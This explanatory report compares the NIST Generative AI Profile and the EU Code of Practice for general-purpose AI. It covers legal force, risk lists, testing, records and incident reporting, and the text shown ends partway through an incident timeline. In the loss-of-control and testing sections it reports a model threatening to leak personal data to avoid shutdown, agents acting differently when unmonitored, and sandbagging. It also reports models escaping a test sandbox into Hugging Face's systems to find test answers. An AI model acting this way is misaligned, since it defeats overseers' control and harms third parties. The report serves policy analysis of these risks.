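# The NIST Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI compared

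## What the two documents are and what legal force they have

The NIST Generative AI Profile and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI offer guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency that writes standards and guidance, published the Profile on 26 July 2024. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Both are voluntary, but the Code is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act, which binds every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on those companies with fines. No federal statute backs the Profile, although Texas has since written it into state law.

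### The Profile and its parent framework

The Profile grew out of NIST's older and more general *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the AI RMF. Congress directed NIST to produce a risk management framework for AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context and the risks, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. Each function is divided into subcategories, which describe outcomes that an organisation should achieve. Under Govern 1.3, for example, it should have procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, given how much risk it will tolerate.

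A NIST "profile" applies the subcategories of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to one setting or technology. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered AI 600-1, applies them to generative AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative models. NIST took advice from a public working group, which it limited to four themes: governance, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

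NIST left out AI RMF subcategories that the four themes did not cover, though it noted that it might add them later. As a result, the recommendations cluster around those themes. The Profile names twelve risks and tags each recommendation with the ones it addresses. About seventy recommendations are tagged for information integrity, which includes provenance, and four are tagged for environmental impacts.

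NIST calls these recommendations suggested actions. The tables in the final text list 212 of them across 49 subcategories, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Some accounts still say "over 400", a figure that comes from the draft NIST released for comment in April 2024.

Each action has an identifier, such as GV-1.3-007 for the seventh action under Govern 1.3. Under this one-sentence action, an organisation should devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". Its tags are CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards), information security and information integrity. The action does not specify what counts as unacceptable, who should see the plan or when it should be ready. Like most of the 212 actions, it leaves such details for the organisation to decide according to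 its own risk tolerance. The tags also do not always come from the list of twelve risks. GV-1.4-002, on acceptable use policies, is tagged "Civil Rights violations".

NIST wrote the Profile for a wide range of organisations, including laboratories that train models and hospitals that license chatbots. It leaves each organisation to work out which actions apply to it. The EU rules address only the companies that develop the models.

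### What remains of the Profile after 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to write the Profile, on 20 January 2025. NIST had completed the Profile six months earlier, and the revocation left it in place. The AI RMF did not depend on the order because its mandate comes from the 2020 statute. In June 2026, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* still presented the Profile as a current resource, next to a notice that NIST was revising the AI RMF.

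In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. NIST said in August 2026 that the revision was in progress. The instruction names the AI RMF and not the Profile, but the Profile's twelve risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, so NIST would probably have to change the Profile too if it applied the instruction consistently. Meanwhile, NIST has started another profile, for critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

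On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. By the next day NIST's topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, though the menu still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

### The duties in the AI Act

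The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. A provider is the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that generates language, images or video probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

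Article 53 gives every provider four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model and its testing ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

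Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure directly, so Article 51 uses a proxy: the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common way to estimate the figure is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 4.05 × 10^11 parameters, and Meta trained it on about 1.56 × 10^13 tokens. The product is 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

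A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for these models. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce EU-level systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Making Llama's weights public does not exempt Meta from these duties. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, which is the Act's deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

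The Act states these duties in brief, general terms. "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could mean a two-page memo or a year of laboratory work, so Article 56 has the AI Office facilitate codes of practice that fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. They finished about ten weeks after the statutory deadline of 2 May 2025. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules, which gave the industry a reason to help write a voluntary code.

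The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the duties that Article 53 places on all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number whose models fall under Article 55.

### What a signature proves

The Code does not give its signatories a "presumption of conformity", although commentators sometimes write that it does. The phrase comes from EU product law, where a manufacturer that follows the right standard counts as compliant until an authority shows otherwise. This presumption is valuable because it shifts the burden of proof.

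Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. A provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to conform to the duties that the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55(2) sets the same rules for the systemic-risk duties.

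The presumption of conformity comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The Commission's AI Act request to those two bodies covered high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law, and will not produce a standard for general-purpose models. The Code recognises in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55.

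Article 51 of the Act may add to the confusion because it does contain a presumption about general-purpose models, but one that works against the provider.

Signatories get a more modest benefit. The Commission and the AI Board of member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the AI Office will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other providers should explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. The Code is therefore the default standard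 even for companies that reject it, but the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Pleias. The Safety and Security chapter will have little practical effect on many of the smaller companies, because it applies only to models with systemic risk.

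xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

Meta declined to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the scope of the Act. None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, has signed either. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act still apply to these companies, as they do to any provider that places a model on the EU market. Meta therefore has the same duties as a signatory such as Google, but a less settled way of proving that it meets them.

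### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to punish a breach. It can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or with access to the source code. It can also request that the provider comply or reduce a risk and, as a last resort, that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

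Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion could be fined up to EUR 3 billion.

The AI Office quickly used the first of these powers, sending formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such providers before the authorities, so the account is first-hand but not disinterested. Mätzler describes supervision until then as "very cooperative". The AI Office assumed that providers had used the year to check whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, draft their documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply with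 the Act. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, the recipient of a "simple" request can be fined for giving a false or misleading answer, but not for failing to answer. Article 101 of the AI Act is stricter as written, because it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

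It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to follow up. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including those in units that promote AI research and adoption. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports, and has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Those channels should bring in evidence that a small office could not gather alone.

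### How the Profile acquires legal effect

A company that ignores the Profile breaks no federal rule, and NIST has no power to inspect or fine anyone. Several state legislatures, however, have attached consequences to NIST's texts.

Colorado went furthest with its AI Act of 2024, which required companies that used high-risk AI systems to run a risk management programme that took account of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. The act also gave a defence to companies that discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with such a framework. Colorado repealed the act, including both provisions, in 2026. A narrower Montana law from 2025 requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of the AI RMF or a similar standard. Both states referred to the parent framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance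 Act mentions the Profile itself. It was passed as House Bill 149 and took effect on 1 January 2026 as chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*.

Lawyers read the Texas provision in two ways. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* says a defendant is not liable if it substantially complied with the Profile or another recognised framework, which would make compliance with the Profile a defence in itself. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, from the law firm Wiley, treats compliance as one of several ways a defendant can discover a violation.

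The wording of section 552.105(e)(2) is closer to Wiley's reading. It protects a defendant who discovers a violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review process. A defendant relying on internal review must also substantially comply with the Profile or a comparable framework, so following the Profile is not enough by itself.

Texas mainly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully, so a firm that meant no harm has little need of the defence. A company has 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. Violations that it cannot cure carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

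Texas lawmakers referred to the "most recent version" of the Profile in the clause, so if NIST rewrites the document to match the Action Plan, the condition for a legal defence in Texas changes without a vote by the state legislature. They also accepted other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks for managing AI risk, and a signatory of the EU Code could at least argue that the Code's Safety and Security chapter is one.

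## Which risks each document names

The two lists of risks only partly overlap. Of the Profile's twelve risks, only CBRN fully matches a specified systemic risk in the Code. Loss of control, which every signatory of the Safety and Security chapter must assess, is not among the twelve. Most of the twelve appear in the EU regime only as examples or possible sources of systemic risk.

### The Profile's twelve risks

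NIST chose risks unique to generative AI or made worse by it. It listed them alphabetically, so their numbering is not a ranking.

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or design help for such weapons and other dangerous materials.
2. Confabulation: false output that a model presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content: easier production of threats, incitement and advice on self-harm or crime.
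4. Data privacy: leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data.
5. Environmental impacts: damage to ecosystems from the computing that models need.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform.
7. Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
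8. Information integrity: easier production of content that blurs fact and opinion, including large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: easier hacking and phishing, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content: synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent.
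12. Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from third parties that nobody can trace or has properly vetted.

### The Code's two-part method

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to search for systemic risks and to assess the four specified in Appendix 1.4, whatever else they find. For this reason, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call the list of four a "mandatory floor" in *Regulating AI Agents*.

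- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

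For the open search, a signatory lists further risks from the five types in Appendix 1.1, which concern fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society at large. The appendix gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, privacy, non-human welfare and the concentration of power. Signatories must also consider past incidents, information about similar models and relevant information from the AI Office.

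The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources: 14 capabilities, ten propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other factors, such as the number of users. A candidate counts as a systemic risk only if it has all three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
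- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build on the model.

Six further characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, inform the judgement but are not conditions.

### Where the twelve fall in the EU regime

| Risk in the Profile | Place in the EU regime | Match |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Specified systemic risk | Direct |
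| Confabulation | Model tendency that can be a source of systemic risk; false content is also an example to consider | Conditional |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Example to consider | Conditional |
| Data privacy | Example to consider | Conditional |
| Environmental impacts | Example to consider | Conditional |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discriminatory bias is a model tendency and non-discrimination an example to consider; Appendix 1 does not mention homogenization | Conditional, in part |
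| Human-AI configuration | Public mental health is an example to consider; weak human oversight and inappropriate use are possible sources | Conditional, in part |
| Information integrity | Harmful manipulation, for deliberate campaigns; false content is an example to consider | Partial |
| Information security | Cyber offence, for attacks using the model; security duties under Article 55, for attacks on the model | Split in two |
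| Intellectual property | Copyright chapter | Partial |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Example to consider | Conditional |
| Value chain and component integration | Transparency chapter | Partial |

"Conditional" means that a signatory must consider the subject but needs to treat it as a systemic risk only if it passes the three-part test.

Some of the partial matches are narrower than they look. NIST's information integrity risk covers honest mistakes that spread widely as well as propaganda, whereas the Code's harmful manipulation risk requires a strategy and a target. The European Commission (2025) describes the Code's Copyright chapter as helping providers put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law. That purpose does not cover trademarks and trade secrets, which NIST includes under intellectual property.

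To manage risks in the value chain, NIST wants an organisation to check what it receives from its suppliers, and one suggested action is to keep an inventory of third parties with access to its content. The EU duty instead falls on the model's provider, which must pass information to the companies that build on the model. A hospital buying a chatbot would need both, because it cannot vet a model without information from the provider.

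### CBRN: a close match

The NIST profile and the EU Code both cover help with designing, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both treat lower barriers for malicious actors as the central concern. The Code also covers accidents, and models that increase the harm an already capable attacker could do.

The Profile goes further than the Code in covering biological design tools, specialised systems that are trained on scientific data and may help design new harmful agents. A tool that does only this would probably not be a general-purpose AI model, so the Code would not apply to its developer.

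NIST's account of biological and cyber risks is out of date. In July 2024 it reported research in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to someone planning a biological attack, and it recommended continued monitoring of what AI tools could contribute to weapons planning. The models in those studies are now several generations old. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out, based on its evaluations, that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. NIST's statement that models could find "some vulnerabilities" in computer systems and write code to exploit them is just as dated.

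### Loss of control: no counterpart

None of the Profile's twelve risks covers a model that its operators can no longer direct or switch off. The nearest of its Govern actions is GV-1.7-001, which recommends protocols "to ensure GAI systems are able to be deactivated when necessary" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). The action belongs to a subcategory on retiring systems safely, and NIST tags it under information security and value chain. An organisation could satisfy it with a documented shutdown procedure and a person authorised to carry out that procedure.

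Signatories of the Code must consider whether the model itself might defeat such a procedure. Appendix 1.4 lists deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking as possible routes to loss of control.

NIST deliberately left this subject out, limiting the Profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" in 2024 and excluding "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. Some evidence has appeared since. Gardhouse and her co-authors describe an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, in which its model Claude worked inside a simulated company with a broad goal and access to internal emails. After reading in the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, Claude threatened to reveal personal information it had also found there unless they cancelled the shutdown.

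The experiment shows a model acting against its own shutdown, which is the kind of evidence NIST said it lacked. The setting was artificial, however, and the experiment does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use or whether it would succeed. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI agents can follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently when they do not. If that holds in practice, a successful shutdown drill would be weak evidence that a real shutdown would work.

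### Confabulation: central in one text, conditional in the other

NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, so it can produce a sentence that is likely but false. NIST's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Under the Profile, a hospital has reason to manage this risk even if it uses a small model for a single task.

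The Code lists the tendency to "hallucinate" among its ten propensities. The provider of a model with systemic risk therefore has to consider it, but must then decide whether the resulting risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read "specific":

- The whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Very little would pass, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
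- The level of risk, meaning probability combined with severity, must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- The capability behind the risk must be present in the most advanced models, even if simpler ones share it. Hallucination would pass easily, since every language model generates text.

They would like a broader definition but conclude that the test based on the level of risk fits the law best. The Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond generic ones such as producing text.

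On that reading, confabulation is harder than CBRN to treat as a systemic risk, because better models tend to make fewer errors. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both now old models. For the same amount of use, each remaining error would have to do about 38% more harm on average to keep the overall risk the same. This could happen because advanced models write more convincingly and may attach plausible but misleading sources, which may make people more likely to act on what they read. Wider use would also add to the harm. Hacker and colleagues still see only a "narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk.

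Another part of the AI Act can require risk management for such errors in high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many chatbot uses do not count as high-risk.

### Why the lists differ

The Profile is for any organisation that develops or uses generative AI, so the risks it names include everyday failures of ordinary products. The Safety and Security chapter is for far fewer organisations. Its chairs said, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had drafted it assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. A list dominated by rare but very large harms makes more sense for those companies than it would for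 a hospital.

The NIST Profile leaves speculative risks for a later edition, while the Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. A provider therefore cannot dismiss loss of control just because it has not happened yet.

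NIST's approach kept the Profile focused on problems that organisations already had, but its list of risks went out of date quickly. The Code's approach can lead companies to spend effort on dangers that never occur. Given how fast model capabilities have changed since 2024, the risk of wasted effort looks easier to justify for developers of the most advanced models than for everyone else.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

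The Profile also uses the phrase "systemic risks", but with a different meaning. In footnote 5, NIST suggests one way to group the twelve risks, derived in part from a UK report on advanced AI. The groups are technical failures, misuse by humans, and "ecosystem / societal risks (or systemic risks)". NIST puts data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property in the last group.

None of the three risks that NIST groups as systemic (data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property) is a specified systemic risk under the Code, which covers intellectual property in a separate chapter. The Code always treats CBRN risk as systemic, while NIST places it in the misuse group. NIST uses "systemic" for harm to society or the environment at large. The EU definition also requires large-scale harm, but ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

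In finance, "systemic risk" has an older meaning: the breakdown of a whole system as failures spread from one part to the next. Hacker and colleagues trace this meaning to bank runs and the 2008 crisis. The Profile includes a similar idea in action GV-1.3-005, which mentions "algorithmic monoculture", where many organisations rely on the same model for important decisions and so fail together. NIST tags that action for harmful bias and homogenization.

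### The dispute over fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Code has a "fundamental rights gap". Its drafters disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which may already be affecting people. The four specified risks mostly reflect the first view, and fundamental rights appear among them only briefly, under harmful manipulation.

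However, Appendix 1.1 includes risks to fundamental rights among the five types of risk that a signatory must consider, with non-discrimination and privacy among the examples. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) also reads the chapter as requiring providers to look beyond the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this route but doubt that providers and the AI Office will use it in practice.

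They conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk. Research on bias and model size is mixed, but they cite evidence that implicit bias grows with size in some model families. They also argue that the most advanced models spread bias further because more people use them for more purposes. They reach the same conclusion about environmental harm because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water.

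The weakness is that the provider applies the test to its own model. It cannot exclude cyber offence from its assessment, but it can conclude that discrimination is not specific enough to advanced capabilities. xAI, which has signed the Safety and Security chapter, could make a similar argument about abusive imagery. Hacker and colleagues cite its model Grok, which produced intimate images without consent at scale on the social network X, but they also note that much less advanced image models can "undress" people in photographs. xAI could therefore argue that the harm is not specific to the most advanced models. The AI Office could answer that Grok's reach and quality raised the level of risk. Outsiders may not learn how such disputes end because, as CSET points out, signatories have to publish summaries of their risk reports only under limited conditions.

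### What the Action Plan would remove

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* presented its deletions from the AI RMF as a way to protect free speech and ensure the AI the government buys reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas". If NIST also cut references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the Profile, this would affect three of the twelve risks to different degrees.

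- Information integrity is the most exposed, because NIST's definition refers to "dis- and mis-information campaigns". The edits could also reach confabulation, which NIST describes as a source of misinformation.
- Harmful bias or homogenization depends on how broadly NIST interprets diversity, equity and inclusion. Action GV-2.1-002, for example, recommends incident response teams "with diverse composition". Testing whether a model works equally well in different languages could survive as a matter of quality.
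- Environmental impacts might survive a literal edit, because NIST's definition speaks of computing resources and ecosystems and does not mention climate change. The accompanying discussion compares the carbon emissions from training one model to those of 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York.

The Code's examples would still include false content, non-discrimination and the environment. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies relying on the AI RMF may have to supplement it to keep managing the risks that NIST removes.

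## Testing, documentation and incident reports

After identifying risks, a developer has to measure them in a model, keep records and report what goes wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how the two documents apply to this work. OpenAI has signed the whole Code and offers the model in Europe, where it almost certainly counts as a model with systemic risk. In July 2026, the model took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

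### Testing before release

The Profile recommends a test plan and a response policy for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities "before developing highly capable models" (GV-1.3-003). It also recommends internal and external evaluations before and after release (GV-1.2-002).

Under the Measure actions in the NIST profile, testers should regularly look for ways around the model's safeguards (MS-2.6-007). They should also check whether people could use the model to attack other systems, for instance by having it write malicious code or more convincing phishing messages (MS-2.7-007). People who red-team a model, deliberately probing it for flaws, should not have helped develop it (MS-1.3-003).

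NIST is most specific about bias. It names benchmarks such as Winogender, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and suggests field tests with different groups of users. For CBRN and cyber risks, the Measure tables list no benchmarks and give no score at which a developer should be concerned.

Appendix A.1.4 of the Profile warns that a model may pass a professional licensing exam and still be unreliable in that profession, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change test results. NIST therefore suggests also testing in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002) and not drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001).

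The European Commission's Code addresses the same weakness by setting quality conditions for evaluations. Under Appendix 3.1, an evaluation must have internal validity (the result is accurate within the test), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. Signatories can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

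A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code therefore requires "model elicitation", which means trying to draw out everything the model can do. Testers must at least match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model. If those people could realistically retrain it or connect it to hacking tools, the testers must try that too. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test.

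Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testers need enough computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The appendix gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A quick test before a launch would satisfy the Profile's general advice much more easily than these provisions.

### Outside evaluators

NIST suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk (GV-3.2-001) and leaves the developer to decide when one is necessary. Signatories of the Code must have qualified outside evaluators test the model before release, with two exemptions in Appendix 3.5:

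- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that already qualifies as a safe reference.
- The signatory searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of findings by at most 30 business days. These protections matter because an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to keep quiet about bad results.

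### The decision to release

The Profile recommends setting minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" deployment decisions (GV-1.3-002) and having a plan to halt development or deployment (GV-1.3-007). It does not suggest what the thresholds should be.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a signatory defines measurable risk tiers, based on what the model can do, for each of the four specified systemic risks. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory then applies a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

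For example, suppose OpenAI set the threshold for a cyber tier at 60% of a set of hacking tasks (the Code contains no such figures), and its model solved 50%. If better tools could plausibly add 15 percentage points, the model's real ability might be 65%. OpenAI would then need the safeguards it had planned for that tier, even though the measured score was below the threshold.

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

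The company sets its own limits under both documents, so a lenient company could set them high. But under the Code, it has to justify them in a Safety and Security Framework, its written account of how it manages systemic risk, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. Officials can compare these limits and estimates with what the company later does.

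The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A company must submit its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, but the AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. OpenAI could therefore release a model before any official had read the full evidence for its safety.

### Records and who sees them

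A developer that follows the Profile would record much of the information the EU wants. Action MS-2.9-002 suggests documenting a model's architecture, data sources, training methods, evaluation data and limitations. Other actions recommend policies for recording the history of training data (GV-1.2-001), an inventory that lists known problems and the people responsible for oversight (GV-1.6-003), and a retention policy for test records (GV-1.5-003).

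None of these actions specifies which authority should receive the records or how long to keep them. GV-1.2-001 also allows for "the proprietary nature of training approaches". A company could follow all four actions without disclosing any of its records.

The EU requires several separate records:

| Record | Main contents | Who can see it | Updates or retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content | The public | Updated if further training changes the data |
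| Model Documentation Form | Architecture, size, training process, data sources, computing and energy use | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model see part of it | Earlier versions kept until ten years after the model's release |
| Model Report | Test results, safeguards and reasons for release | AI Office | Updated at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
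| Supporting documents | Detailed accounts of the architecture, tests and safeguards | AI Office on request | Kept for at least ten years after release |

Providers must supply a training-data summary whether or not they sign the Code. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, they list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper could use the list to check whether its site was a major source, but the summary does not identify individual articles.

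The Model Documentation Form in the Code's Transparency chapter collects the information that Article 53 requires. If a company that builds on the model asks for more information, a signatory normally has 14 days to answer.

The Model Report contains the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from choosing only flattering examples, but five is a small number. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its test runs, the chance that at least one of n samples shows it is

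1 − (1 − p)^n

Five samples give a 41% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in one run in ten, and about a 5% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred. The AI Office would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number", so the five samples are best understood as a first check.

### What counts as an incident

NIST and the AI Act define incidents by nearly the same harms: damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and harm to property or the environment. The Act has a higher threshold, because harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious", and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. NIST also includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

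In the Profile, NIST suggests that organisations decide on a minimum set of fields for incident reports, such as a title, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected (GV-4.3-002). A report under Measure 9.2 of the Code also covers the chain of events, the company's response and the root cause.

When NIST published the Profile, it noted in Appendix A.1.8 that formal channels for reporting AI incidents did "not currently exist". It could point only to public databases, some of which selected incidents by the amount of media coverage. Signatories of the Code now have a channel to the AI Office, with deadlines in Measure 9.3 that depend on what the model's involvement led to:

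- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The reporting period starts when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. The signatory must report even if it only suspects a reasonably likely causal link. The first report can leave out the root cause. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps the records for at least five years.

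### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, the models left their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum ability, which is the kind of testing the Code calls for. Under Appendix 3.4, signatories commit to considering the security risks of access to such models and protecting their evaluations accordingly. A test also has less internal validity if the model can look up the answers.

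The main disclosures came over six weeks:

- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.
- 19 July: an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity.
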